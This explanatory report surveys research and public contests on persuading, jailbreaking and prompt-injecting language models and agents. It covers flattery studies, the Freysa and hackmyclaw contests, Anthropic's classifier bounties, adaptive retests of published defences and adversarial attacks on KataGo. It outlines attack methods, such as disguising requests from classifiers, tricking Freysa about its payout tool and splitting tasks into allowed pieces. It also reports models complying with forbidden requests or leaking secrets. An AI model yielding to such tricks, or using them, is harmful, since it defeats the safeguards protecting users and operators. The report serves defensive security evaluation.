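Researchers can't randomly assign chief executives to a year of flattery, but they can send a language model the same request thousands of times, with and without praise, and compare the answers. This gives much better evidence of what flattery causes, but it can't reproduce the slow growth of an executive's overconfidence. A model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, don't change during a conversation, although its developer may later train it on users' approval.

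*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven persuasion techniques on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The techniques came from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was part of the team. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which such models are supposed to refuse. For each technique and request, they ran 1,000 conversations that used the technique and 1,000 with a similar message that did not. Compliance averaged 72.0% with the techniques, compared with 33.3% without them.

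Praise had a smaller effect than that average suggests. It raised compliance with the insult request from 28.3% to 49.6%. It made no difference to the drug request, but the model already complied with that request 99.9% of the time without praise.

Compliance with the same drug request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% across the comparison messages, none of which used a persuasion technique. Ordinary differences in wording and context therefore mattered far more than praise did. An attacker who tried several plain versions of a request might do better than one who relied on compliments.

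Meincke and colleagues now call that study preliminary. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which write out some reasoning before they answer. Every request was about how to make one of six regulated substances. Praise raised compliance from 19% to 26%, while average compliance across all seven techniques rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

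| Technique | Insult request, 2025 | Regulated substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 28% to 50% | 19% to 26% |
| Favour done first | 12% to 23% | 24% to 31% |
| Appeal to authority | 32% to 72% | 25% to 35% |
| Time pressure | 13% to 85% | 54% to 63% |
| Claim that others do it | 90% to 96% | 57% to 76% |
| Shared identity | 2% to 47% | 23% to 45% |
| Smaller request first | 19% to 100% | 47% to 83% |

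In the 2026 study, the researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, because a technique's effect can't be seen if the answer is always the same. The percentages therefore don't show how often these models give out dangerous information in general. The researchers also warn against using the results to rank the techniques, because each one's effect depends heavily on its wording.

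Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* describes the smaller effects in 2026 as a sign that newer models are harder to sway. That may be true, but the two studies also used different requests and worded the praise differently. For praise, the only informative result from 2025 concerns a harmless insult, whereas the 2026 requests could lead to real harm.

There is better evidence that newer models sometimes recognise flattery. One model's written reasoning included the line "The user is trying to butter me up". *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Meincke and Shapiro as saying that compliance falls sharply when a model detects a persuasion technique, but they gave no figures. They also said they had to disguise some techniques to get them past newer models, so the 2026 results partly reflect adaptive attacks.

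A technique that works on people can have opposite effects on different models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) studied the technique of making a large request and, once it is refused, a smaller one. In the best-known experiment on people, from 1975, this raised agreement to the smaller request from 16.7% to 50%. Jordan tested nine models in August 2026, asking for negative opinions about types of institution. Compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 but fell from 24.7% to 1.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all nine models, the technique raised compliance on four, lowered it on three and made no clear difference on two.

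Jordan also found that a harmless factual question at the start of the conversation made all nine models less likely to comply with the request that followed. When the same models faced requests they had sometimes refused in public tests, the technique produced no significant gain on any of the six that Jordan tried. Jordan did not test praise, but the results are a reason not to assume that praise affects all models the same way.

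Most of these experiments test whether a model will break a rule. An AI system that grades work is closer to an official or executive who chooses between people. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), language models scored wrong answers to maths problems from 0 to 5. The researchers added flattery to some answers without changing the maths. Across four models and six sets of problems, flattery raised the average score in 16 of 24 cases. The average increase in those 16 cases was 1.21%, which would raise a score of 3.50 to about 3.54.

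This is weak evidence that flattery had any effect, since 24 coin tosses produce at least 16 heads about 8% of the time. Appeals to the grader's consistency were more effective, raising scores in 22 cases by an average of 3.55%. All the models are now old, and larger ones were not much more resistant than smaller ones. The increases are small, but if a grader passes every answer above a fixed score, they could change the result for answers just below it.

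## Public contests to break an AI system for a prize

People who enter a public contest to break an AI system can win money, whereas the researchers who flattered language models gained nothing from succeeding. Organisers usually publish how many people tried, how often, and when somebody won. These records allow a rough comparison between the size of the prize and the pressure on the system.

### Freysa and the rising entry fee

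Freysa was an AI agent that controlled a pool of cryptocurrency, with instructions never to give the money away. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and the first person to talk it into a transfer would win the pool. The game opened on 22 November 2024 and lasted about a week. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 players sent 482 messages, the last of which won about $47,000.

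The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, so the fee doubled about every 89 messages. The organisers added 70% of each fee to the prize pool, which started at $3,000 according to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's published code. The table uses these rules to reconstruct how the fee and the pool grew. The last column is the fee divided by the pool, which is the chance of success a player needed to break even.

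| Message | Fee | Pool | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $10 | $3,000 | 0.3% |
| 100th | $22 | $4,000 | 0.5% |
| 200th | $47 | $6,300 | 0.7% |
| 300th | $102 | $11,300 | 0.9% |
| 400th | $222 | $22,000 | 1.0% |
| 482nd | $420 | $39,800 | 1.1% |

The final fee and pool were somewhat higher, perhaps partly because players paid in ether, a cryptocurrency whose dollar price changes. Willison (2024), in *0xfreysa/agent*, gives the final fee as $444.36, while The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* gives $449.22. With $47,000 in the pool, a message at either price was worth sending if the player thought it had more than about a 0.95% chance of winning.

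The fee rose faster than the pool, so a message became a worse bet as the prize grew, unless the player had a better idea than earlier players. One of the 482 messages succeeded, or about 0.2%, which is below the rate needed to break even at any stage of the game. Players as a group paid more in fees than the prize was worth. Some may also have paid because the rules promised part of the pool to whoever sent the last message if time ran out without a winner.

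The attempts varied a lot in sophistication. Some players posed as security auditors, and others made philosophical or emotional appeals. The winner convinced the model that its tool for paying out money was for accepting deposits, and then offered a donation. That attack depended on knowing how Freysa worked, which any player could learn from the instructions and code the organisers had published. A high fee gives players a reason to prepare more carefully, so the quality of attempts may have risen with the price. The Block doesn't date its examples, so we can't tell from them whether it did.

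The fee also kept people away, so the organisers capped it at $20 for a second game, because "many humans were scared to message Freysa" at the earlier prices. When the pool reached $12,920, a player needed only a 0.15% chance of winning to break even. Somebody won it with a similar trick. A third game, in which players had to get Freysa to say "I love you", paid out $20,843.

Charging for attempts is a defence, but it did not protect the prize pool in any of the three games. The first game also cannot show that a bigger prize caused the loss, because the prize, the fee and the number of failed attempts that players could learn from all rose together, and the game ended with the first success.

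### Six thousand emails and no leak

In February 2026 the developer Fernando Irarrázaval ran hackmyclaw, a contest with free attempts and a small prize. Contestants tried to extract secrets by email from Fiu, an AI agent that read incoming messages, which made the contest a test of indirect prompt injection. Fiu ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI assistants, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. It could open the file containing the secrets but had about 15 lines of instructions never to reveal them.

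Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, counted 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in the first three days. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, put the final totals at about 2,000 people and 6,000 attempts, and nobody obtained the secrets.

The prize was $100 at launch, according to a blog post from that day, *Someone's Trying to Jailbreak My Cousins (And I'm Here For It)*. The contest's website, HackMyClaw (2026), shows that two companies and an anonymous donor had helped raise it to $1,000 by 26 February. At least two-thirds of the emails arrived before that increase. Most of them came while the contest was at or near the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Publicity seems to have brought in far more attempts than the extra money did.

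A run of failures puts a limit on how likely success can be. If n attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 6,000 attempts, the limit is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If the true chance of a leak per attempt were higher, fewer than one in 20 contests of that size would end without a leak.

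That is a good result for 15 lines of instructions, but it would justify trusting the agent with modest sums only. At $1 an email, an attack that works one time in 2,000 breaks even when the prize is $2,000. If the agent approves $50,000 invoices, as in the earlier example, it would take 150,000 failed emails in a row to show that the attack is unprofitable.

Even the one-in-2,000 figure depends on the attempts being independent, which they were not. Fiu checked its email every hour, and later every three hours, so it read many attacks together. On Hacker News, the user jimrandomh told Irarrázaval (who posts there as cuchoi) that the weak attempts in a batch would make the subtle ones easier to spot. Irarrázaval's account supports this. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began to skip emails that looked like more of the same. Around the 500th, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested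 a security exercise.

A planted email in an ordinary inbox would arrive among real invoices and meeting requests, with no such warning. If only the first 500 emails were a fair test, the limit rises to 0.6%. Irarrázaval restarted the agent several times to stop it from skipping messages, so some of the later emails may also have been fair tests.

The attempts also varied. One person sent 20 variations of an attack in four minutes, and counting those as 20 separate tests would overstate how much was tested. Counting people instead of emails gives a limit of 0.15% per person. More importantly, the calculation applies only to attackers like those who took part. Most of them sent a single message and got no answer, so they learned little from failing.

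A better-funded attacker could build a copy of the agent, try thousands of emails on it in private, and send only the one that worked. The contestants could have done this too, since Irarrázaval published Fiu's configuration, but it would have been a lot of work for $1,000. The rules also allowed Irarrázaval to publish any email sent to Fiu, so anybody who already had a method worth more than the prize had a good reason not to use it in the contest.

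Irrarázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. Willison was surprised that the agent resisted the attacks and believes that AI companies' training against prompt injection is working. He still advises against using such an agent where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

The attacks did some harm even without a leak. Google suspended the agent's email account for three days because of the traffic. Running the model cost about $500, or around eight cents per email, while the senders paid nothing.

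### Anthropic's invited testers and the public

Anthropic's contests for its constitutional classifiers come closer to testing whether resistance lasts, because two groups of attackers tried to break the same kind of defence. The classifiers are separate AI models that check what a user sends to the main model and what the model writes back. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifier that checks answers scores the text as the model produces it and can stop an answer partway through.

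The contests focused on universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic worries about these most because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable help with each.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first contest in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants submitted 113 reports over two months. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. One seemed to at first, but a software error had let some text through after the classifier flagged it.

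That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, which made it far too strict for normal use. Anthropic then developed a version that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In a static test of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, 4.4% succeeded against this version, compared with 86% against the model without classifiers.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a system that used these classifiers, apparently in their more practical form. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results.

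| | Invited round | Public round |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours of work | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Largest single prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

For the first five days, nobody in the public round got through all eight questions, which concerned chemical weapons. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline universal. The most successful methods disguised requests or answers so that the classifiers did not recognise them.

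More people took part in the public round, but they didn't clearly put in more work. The invited round took an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and most of that range lies above the public total. So the amount of effort probably doesn't explain why the public group succeeded.

Other differences between the contests may explain the result. The public round probably used a less strict system. It also gave players an automatic grader that showed whether an answer was detailed enough, so they could adjust an attack and try again. For most of the invited round, testers got only one retry after feedback. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader and would have to test the AI's instructions by following them. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

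The prizes may have helped players succeed. Anthropic announced them on the third day, and the first complete successes came three days later, but by then players had also had most of a week to practise.

The invited testers showed that a very strict prototype could resist their attacks, but Anthropic could not offer that prototype to ordinary users. The result gave little evidence about how secure a usable version would be. Other test results may be similarly limited whenever a developer tests a defence and then loosens it because customers complain about refusals.

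Anthropic paid about $20 per estimated hour in the invited contest and $15 in the public one, well below what a security specialist would normally charge. A criminal group or a government could pay much more, and could also save money by hiring only the four people who succeeded and not the other 335.

### Stronger classifiers and better-equipped attackers

Some methods that beat the 2025 classifiers worked because the request and the answer each looked harmless on its own. Anthropic's later classifiers judge the two together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four designs that contestants attacked for pay, with top rewards between $25,000 and $35,000. They call a method a high-risk flaw if it gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

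| Defence | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks found by contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer judged separately | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version, which Anthropic designed to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused 0.05% of ordinary requests in a month-long trial. Contestants spent about 1,736 hours attacking it and found about 5 high-risk flaws per million attempts, down from 19 per million for the oldest design.

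The counts behind that improvement are small. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and about a third of the time they would produce none by chance. The same calculation gives a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk flaw. The final version may well be stronger, but this contest alone is weak evidence of that.

A long run of failed attempts can be weak evidence that a system is secure. Contestants made 569,000 attempts on the third design without finding a universal jailbreak. If those attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the true chance of success per attempt would almost certainly have been below one in 190,000. Yet experts working outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for the same design. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote, adding that the experts needed substantial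 effort and automated tools.

The time that successful attackers needed is in some ways more informative than the share of attempts that worked. Contestants estimated that they spent an average of 27 hours on each universal jailbreak of the oldest design and 100 hours on the only one found for the second. These figures leave out everyone who tried and failed, so they understate the effort required of somebody who doesn't know whom to hire. But a universal jailbreak can be used many times and passed on to others, which spreads the effort, whereas the winner of Freysa's pool could empty it only once.

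A jailbroken model may also give worse help than an unprotected one. Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising methods to a test of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy limits the damage a jailbreak can do, but the gap between the two methods suggests that attackers could look for others that reduce accuracy less.

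### Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and a jailbreak of it would have been worth more than one of any earlier public Claude model. In a test that used flaws in the Firefox browser, the underlying model without its safeguards wrote a complete working attack in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore added classifiers for hacking alongside those for weapons. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5.

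Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the testing report that accompanied its release, gives the results of attacks on these safeguards. A public contest run with the security company Gray Swan had drawn about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, representing roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, although two methods worked on single, simpler tasks. A smaller private contest drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

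Several restrictions made the public contest easier for the defence. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's, not Fable 5 itself. They could not connect their own programs directly to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks. They also could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifiers blocked them.

Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, got further. Within a few hours, they found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably complete long tasks before the release. The institute cautions that these times do not show how strong the safeguards are compared with others, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

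Trajectory Labs, a testing company, found a way to exploit a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards. It had developed the method against an earlier version and took five days to adapt it to the final one. Another company, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. As in CAISI's test of an older Claude model, blocking every known attack did not mean that specialists would fail with new ones.

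Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but does not claim they are unbreakable. It plans to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. Quick repairs make an attack less profitable by shortening the time it works, even if they do nothing to prevent the first success.

The first public claim of success came soon after the release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It also said the hacker had coaxed the model past its own refusals but had not defeated the separate classifiers, so the dispute was partly about what counts as a jailbreak.

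Later that month the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5, citing security concerns. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored global access about two weeks afterwards. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes the new safeguards Anthropic introduced in response. Within a month of the release, the system tested in the system card was no longer exactly the one people were using.

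The next version, Fable 5.1, was released in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. A commentary on the card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, explains that such a jailbreak must give the attacker a significant new ability, work across many tasks, be easy to use, and be easy to discover. It objects that this definition is demanding. Someone who wants to break into one company needs a method for only that task, and a method that is hard to discover may stay secret and useful for longer.

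Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Its most promising methods split a task into requests that the safeguards allow, which less capable models could also have answered. 10a Labs tried 6,700 prompts without success. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which can rewind a conversation after a block, completed 4.5% of its tasks, compared with 4.6% against Fable 5. In the June tests, it completed 57% against Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.

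These results suggest that the newer safeguards are much harder to beat than those on Opus 4.8, at least for the attackers who have tried. But 74 hours is a short test for a defence of this kind, since the contestant who found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's second classifier design needed 100 hours.

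## Published AI defences retested by attackers who adapt

Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its classifiers and changes them when an attack succeeds. Developers of published defences more often test their own work against existing attacks. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, retested twelve such defences with adaptive attacks, some by people and some by programs. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

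The defences take four approaches. Some add instructions to the model's input. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Other defences train the model on examples of attacks. A third group, filters, uses separate, smaller models to block suspicious text. The fourth, hidden checks, relies on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions again, planted text probably caused them.

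| Type of defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching) | As low as 1% | 95–99% |
| Training on attacks (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
| Filters (PIGuard, Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor) | 0–28% | 71–94% |
| Hidden checks (MELON) | 0% | 89% |

MetaSecAlign's developers reported the 2%, and Nasr and colleagues measured the other fixed-attack rates. The adaptive rates are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except MetaSecAlign's, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

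The remaining four defences went through different tests. Attackers succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds instructions to prevent jailbreaks, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which train the model. Against Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden check, they redirected the model about as well as they could with no defence.

The 1% in the table makes Spotlighting look more effective than it is. It was measured with Spotlighting added to MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack 95% of the time on its own. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time with no added defence, but the adaptive search beat it in 75% of scenarios.

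These percentages are the share of 80 simulated tasks in which the search program succeeded at least once in up to 800 tries. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 tries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The retest favoured the attackers because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much an ordinary criminal would have to spend. Some attack programs received the developers' own description of the defence, and the search program could see the suspicion score a filter gave each attempt, which few real attackers can. The defences faced different tests, so the results can't be used to rank them. GPT-5 Mini was harder to beat than the other models, and attacks on it succeeded between 47% and 81%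 of the time, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise those rates but did not test this.

### What human attackers added

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people tried to mislead an agent with planted instructions in 40 challenges covering ten models and five defences. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place, and between them they beat every challenge.

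At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the program. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Much of the human advantage therefore came from the number and variety of people, and a valuable target would also attract many different attackers.

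Low success rates per submission gave little protection. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models, but because hundreds of people were trying, the defence still had 69 recorded failures.

The share of successful submissions can also make a defence look worse than it is. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it. The higher share probably reflects repeat submissions rather than an agent that was easier to fool. Contestants earned more points for shorter attacks, so those who had found one that worked had a reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of it.

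### How much the attacker needs to know

An earlier retest, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), gave attackers complete access, including to the models' parameters. It tested eight defences on agents running on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. Ordinary attacks on the undefended agents had succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. The defended Llama agent was therefore much more vulnerable to adaptive attacks than the undefended one was to ordinary attacks.

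Zhan and colleagues also separated the effect of adapting to a defence from the effect of using a stronger attack. One of the eight defences rewords outside text before the agent reads it. Against the Llama agent, attacks that a program optimised without accounting for this defence succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 54% when the program accounted for it. The study used only 100 test cases. It also tested each defence separately, so it doesn't show how well several would work together.

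Most outsiders have no such access. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied an attacker who doesn't know which defence an agent uses or what its user will ask, and learns only whether each attempt worked. It tested ten defences on five models and gave the attacker a small budget. Fixed tests often overstated the protection even against this weaker attacker. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Nasr and colleagues recorded much higher rates for PIGuard on other models, from 49% to 71%, which suggests that inside knowledge and a larger budget help the attacker.

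Agents were much easier to mislead when the user gave them more discretion by not naming an action and leaving them to do whatever an email or document called for. This discretion makes an assistant both more useful and more exposed, because text written by strangers helps determine what it does.

Attackers also need less expertise of their own than they used to. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, describes using AI coding assistants to read a defence's code, work out its assumptions and write attacks tailored to them. On three recent defences, including MELON and Data Sentinel, this raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%. If a defence was safe because few people would bother to study it, it loses that protection when a program can study it for them.

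### Repetition and learning

The number of attempts a test allows can matter as much as the attacker's knowledge. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack one another in 21 scenarios. In one, the attacker tries to get a paper accepted by forging a change to a reviewer's score, and in another it tries to extract a password. The attacking model saw every reply and had up to 15 rounds, while the defending model began each round with no memory of the previous one.

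| Defending model | Attacks successful in the first round | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Each row summarises 315 contests. The version Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gave slightly higher 15-round figures, ranging from 8.3% to 19.0%. Attack success was still rising when the 15-round budget ran out, so the models had not become safe by then.

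The table alone doesn't show that attackers learned anything. A model that withstands 315 first attempts could still have almost a 1% chance of failing each time, and at 1%, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore gave attackers 15 tries each and compared those that could see their earlier attempts with those that could not. Attackers that could see them won 13 of 36 contests, and the others won none. In these scenarios, at least, the attackers succeeded because they learned from earlier refusals.

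Memory also helped the defender. In another comparison, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defending model started afresh each time, but only 17 when it kept the conversation in memory. Fiu, the email agent in the hackmyclaw contest, grew suspicious after hundreds of attacks. A patient attacker would prefer an agent without memory, or would spread the attempts over many accounts.

An attack that has worked once is likely to work again on the same model. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67% of the replays succeeded against the original model and only 12% against the other two. This helps explain why fixed tests can make a model look secure. If the attacks come from earlier contests with other models, a low success rate may show only that old attacks transfer poorly, and the new model may still have weaknesses of its own.

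The models' weaknesses also differed by task. In a larger set of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up the password in 38 of 60 contests but never accepted the forged score. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the forged score 47 times and gave up the password 12 times. Real attackers would choose the task a model handles worst, so an average across tasks understates their chances. However, these scenarios tested only what the models wrote, and none of the models could send a payment or take any other action.

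### Training on thousands of similar attacks

Developers often use automated programs to find successful attacks, then train a model to resist them. Finding more attacks does not necessarily improve the training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models. They trained copies of each model on each program's successful attacks, then tested them with three kinds of attack not used in the training. The table shows how often the most successful of the three worked.

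| Model and method of training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for good results | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-8B, rewarded for good results | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, copying good examples | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, copying good examples | 15.0% | 12.5% |

PISmith had found more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but its collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. Each test used 40 tasks, and only the first gap is large, at 19 tasks (47.5%) against 11 (27.5%). The other gaps are one or two tasks. On Llama-8B, the collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671). The evidence that a bigger collection can produce a weaker defence therefore comes mainly from the first comparison, in which PISmith supplied 7,132 attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282.

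The rates are a poor guide to everyday risk. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them when the model was unprotected.

He and colleagues suspected that many of the attacks were rewordings of one another. They grouped each program's attacks by the underlying trick, then scored from 0 to 1 how well those tricks accounted for a separate set of attacks. The score should have kept rising if a program kept finding new tricks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. Both programs were rewarded for variety, but they could earn that reward just by changing the wording.

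PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, rewards the attack program for finding tricks it has not used before. Its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. Training on its attacks with the same two methods reduced the worst results to between 2.5% and 20%. PIPETTE also found more attacks than either rival, so variety was not the only difference, but the result shows that a large collection of attacks does no harm when the attacks vary.

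When the defence also used an improved training method, adaptive attackers with about 250 tries per task succeeded at most 10% of the time on three models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where they had previously succeeded 92.5% of the time. However, the attackers used a small language model to write their attacks and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. The same two attack methods beat an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign at most 12.5% of the time, whereas Nasr and colleagues beat a 70-billion-parameter version 96% of the time. Part of that gap reflects the smaller model's limited ability, since it rarely carried out planted instructions even when undefended. Still, PIPETTE has not yet been tested against attackers as strong as those who broke the twelve earlier defences.

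### The Go program KataGo

Researchers had already seen this pattern in the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Amateurs can defeat this program, but it beats KataGo by leading it into positions, usually involving a large ring of stones, that KataGo badly misjudges. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

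KataGo's strength in ordinary play had not revealed this weakness. The program had learned by playing against itself, so its opponent had the same weakness and never exploited it.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to the program's training. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, a version released in May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94% of 2,000 games, even when the new version chose its moves without looking ahead.

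Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then let the attacker adapt. A version of KataGo from the end of 2023 never lost to the original attacker. After further training against that version, the attacker won 92% of games, using only 8% as much computing as the defence had. The developer also added examples from newer attacks, but a version from May 2024 still lost 56% of games to another attacker, even when searching about a thousand times more per move than it needs for superhuman play.

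The researchers also tried to exhaust the attacks by alternating between attack and defence for nine rounds. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports that each new version of the program learned to resist the attacker it trained against and all the earlier ones. The final attacker still won 42% of games against the final version at the same very high level of search. The researchers also tried a newer type of neural network in the program, but an attacker adapted to it won 78% of games.

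These repairs made attacks harder but not impossible. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the nine-round version searched a moderate amount before each move. When that version searched eight times as much, the attacker won only 4%. Searching more therefore protected against some attackers, but not against the best one.

Go should be an easy place to build a robust system, because the rules are fixed and an attacker can only make legal moves. An agent that reads email faces a much wider range of attacks. But the Go attackers could play as many practice games as they liked against the exact program they wanted to beat, and the owner of an email agent can try to prevent that kind of practice.

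### What a passed test supports

One working attack shows that a system is vulnerable, but a system that withstands a thousand attacks may still be vulnerable to others. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A measured attack success rate is therefore a minimum, because a better attacker may do better and nobody has a method for finding the best possible attacker.

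A pass justifies believing only that attackers with similar skill, knowledge and persistence will probably fail on similar tasks. The result means little unless the test report describes those attackers. Finding no successes after 800 revised attempts by somebody who had read the code justifies far more trust than finding none after one attempt with old attacks. The result also applies only to the version tested, and it is less reliable if the model can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

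Fixed tests remain useful within those limits because they take little effort to run and show whether an update has reopened an old weakness. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having because they stop careless or opportunistic attackers. An agent that approves small refunds may attract only those attackers, but one that approves large invoices would also attract more determined ones.

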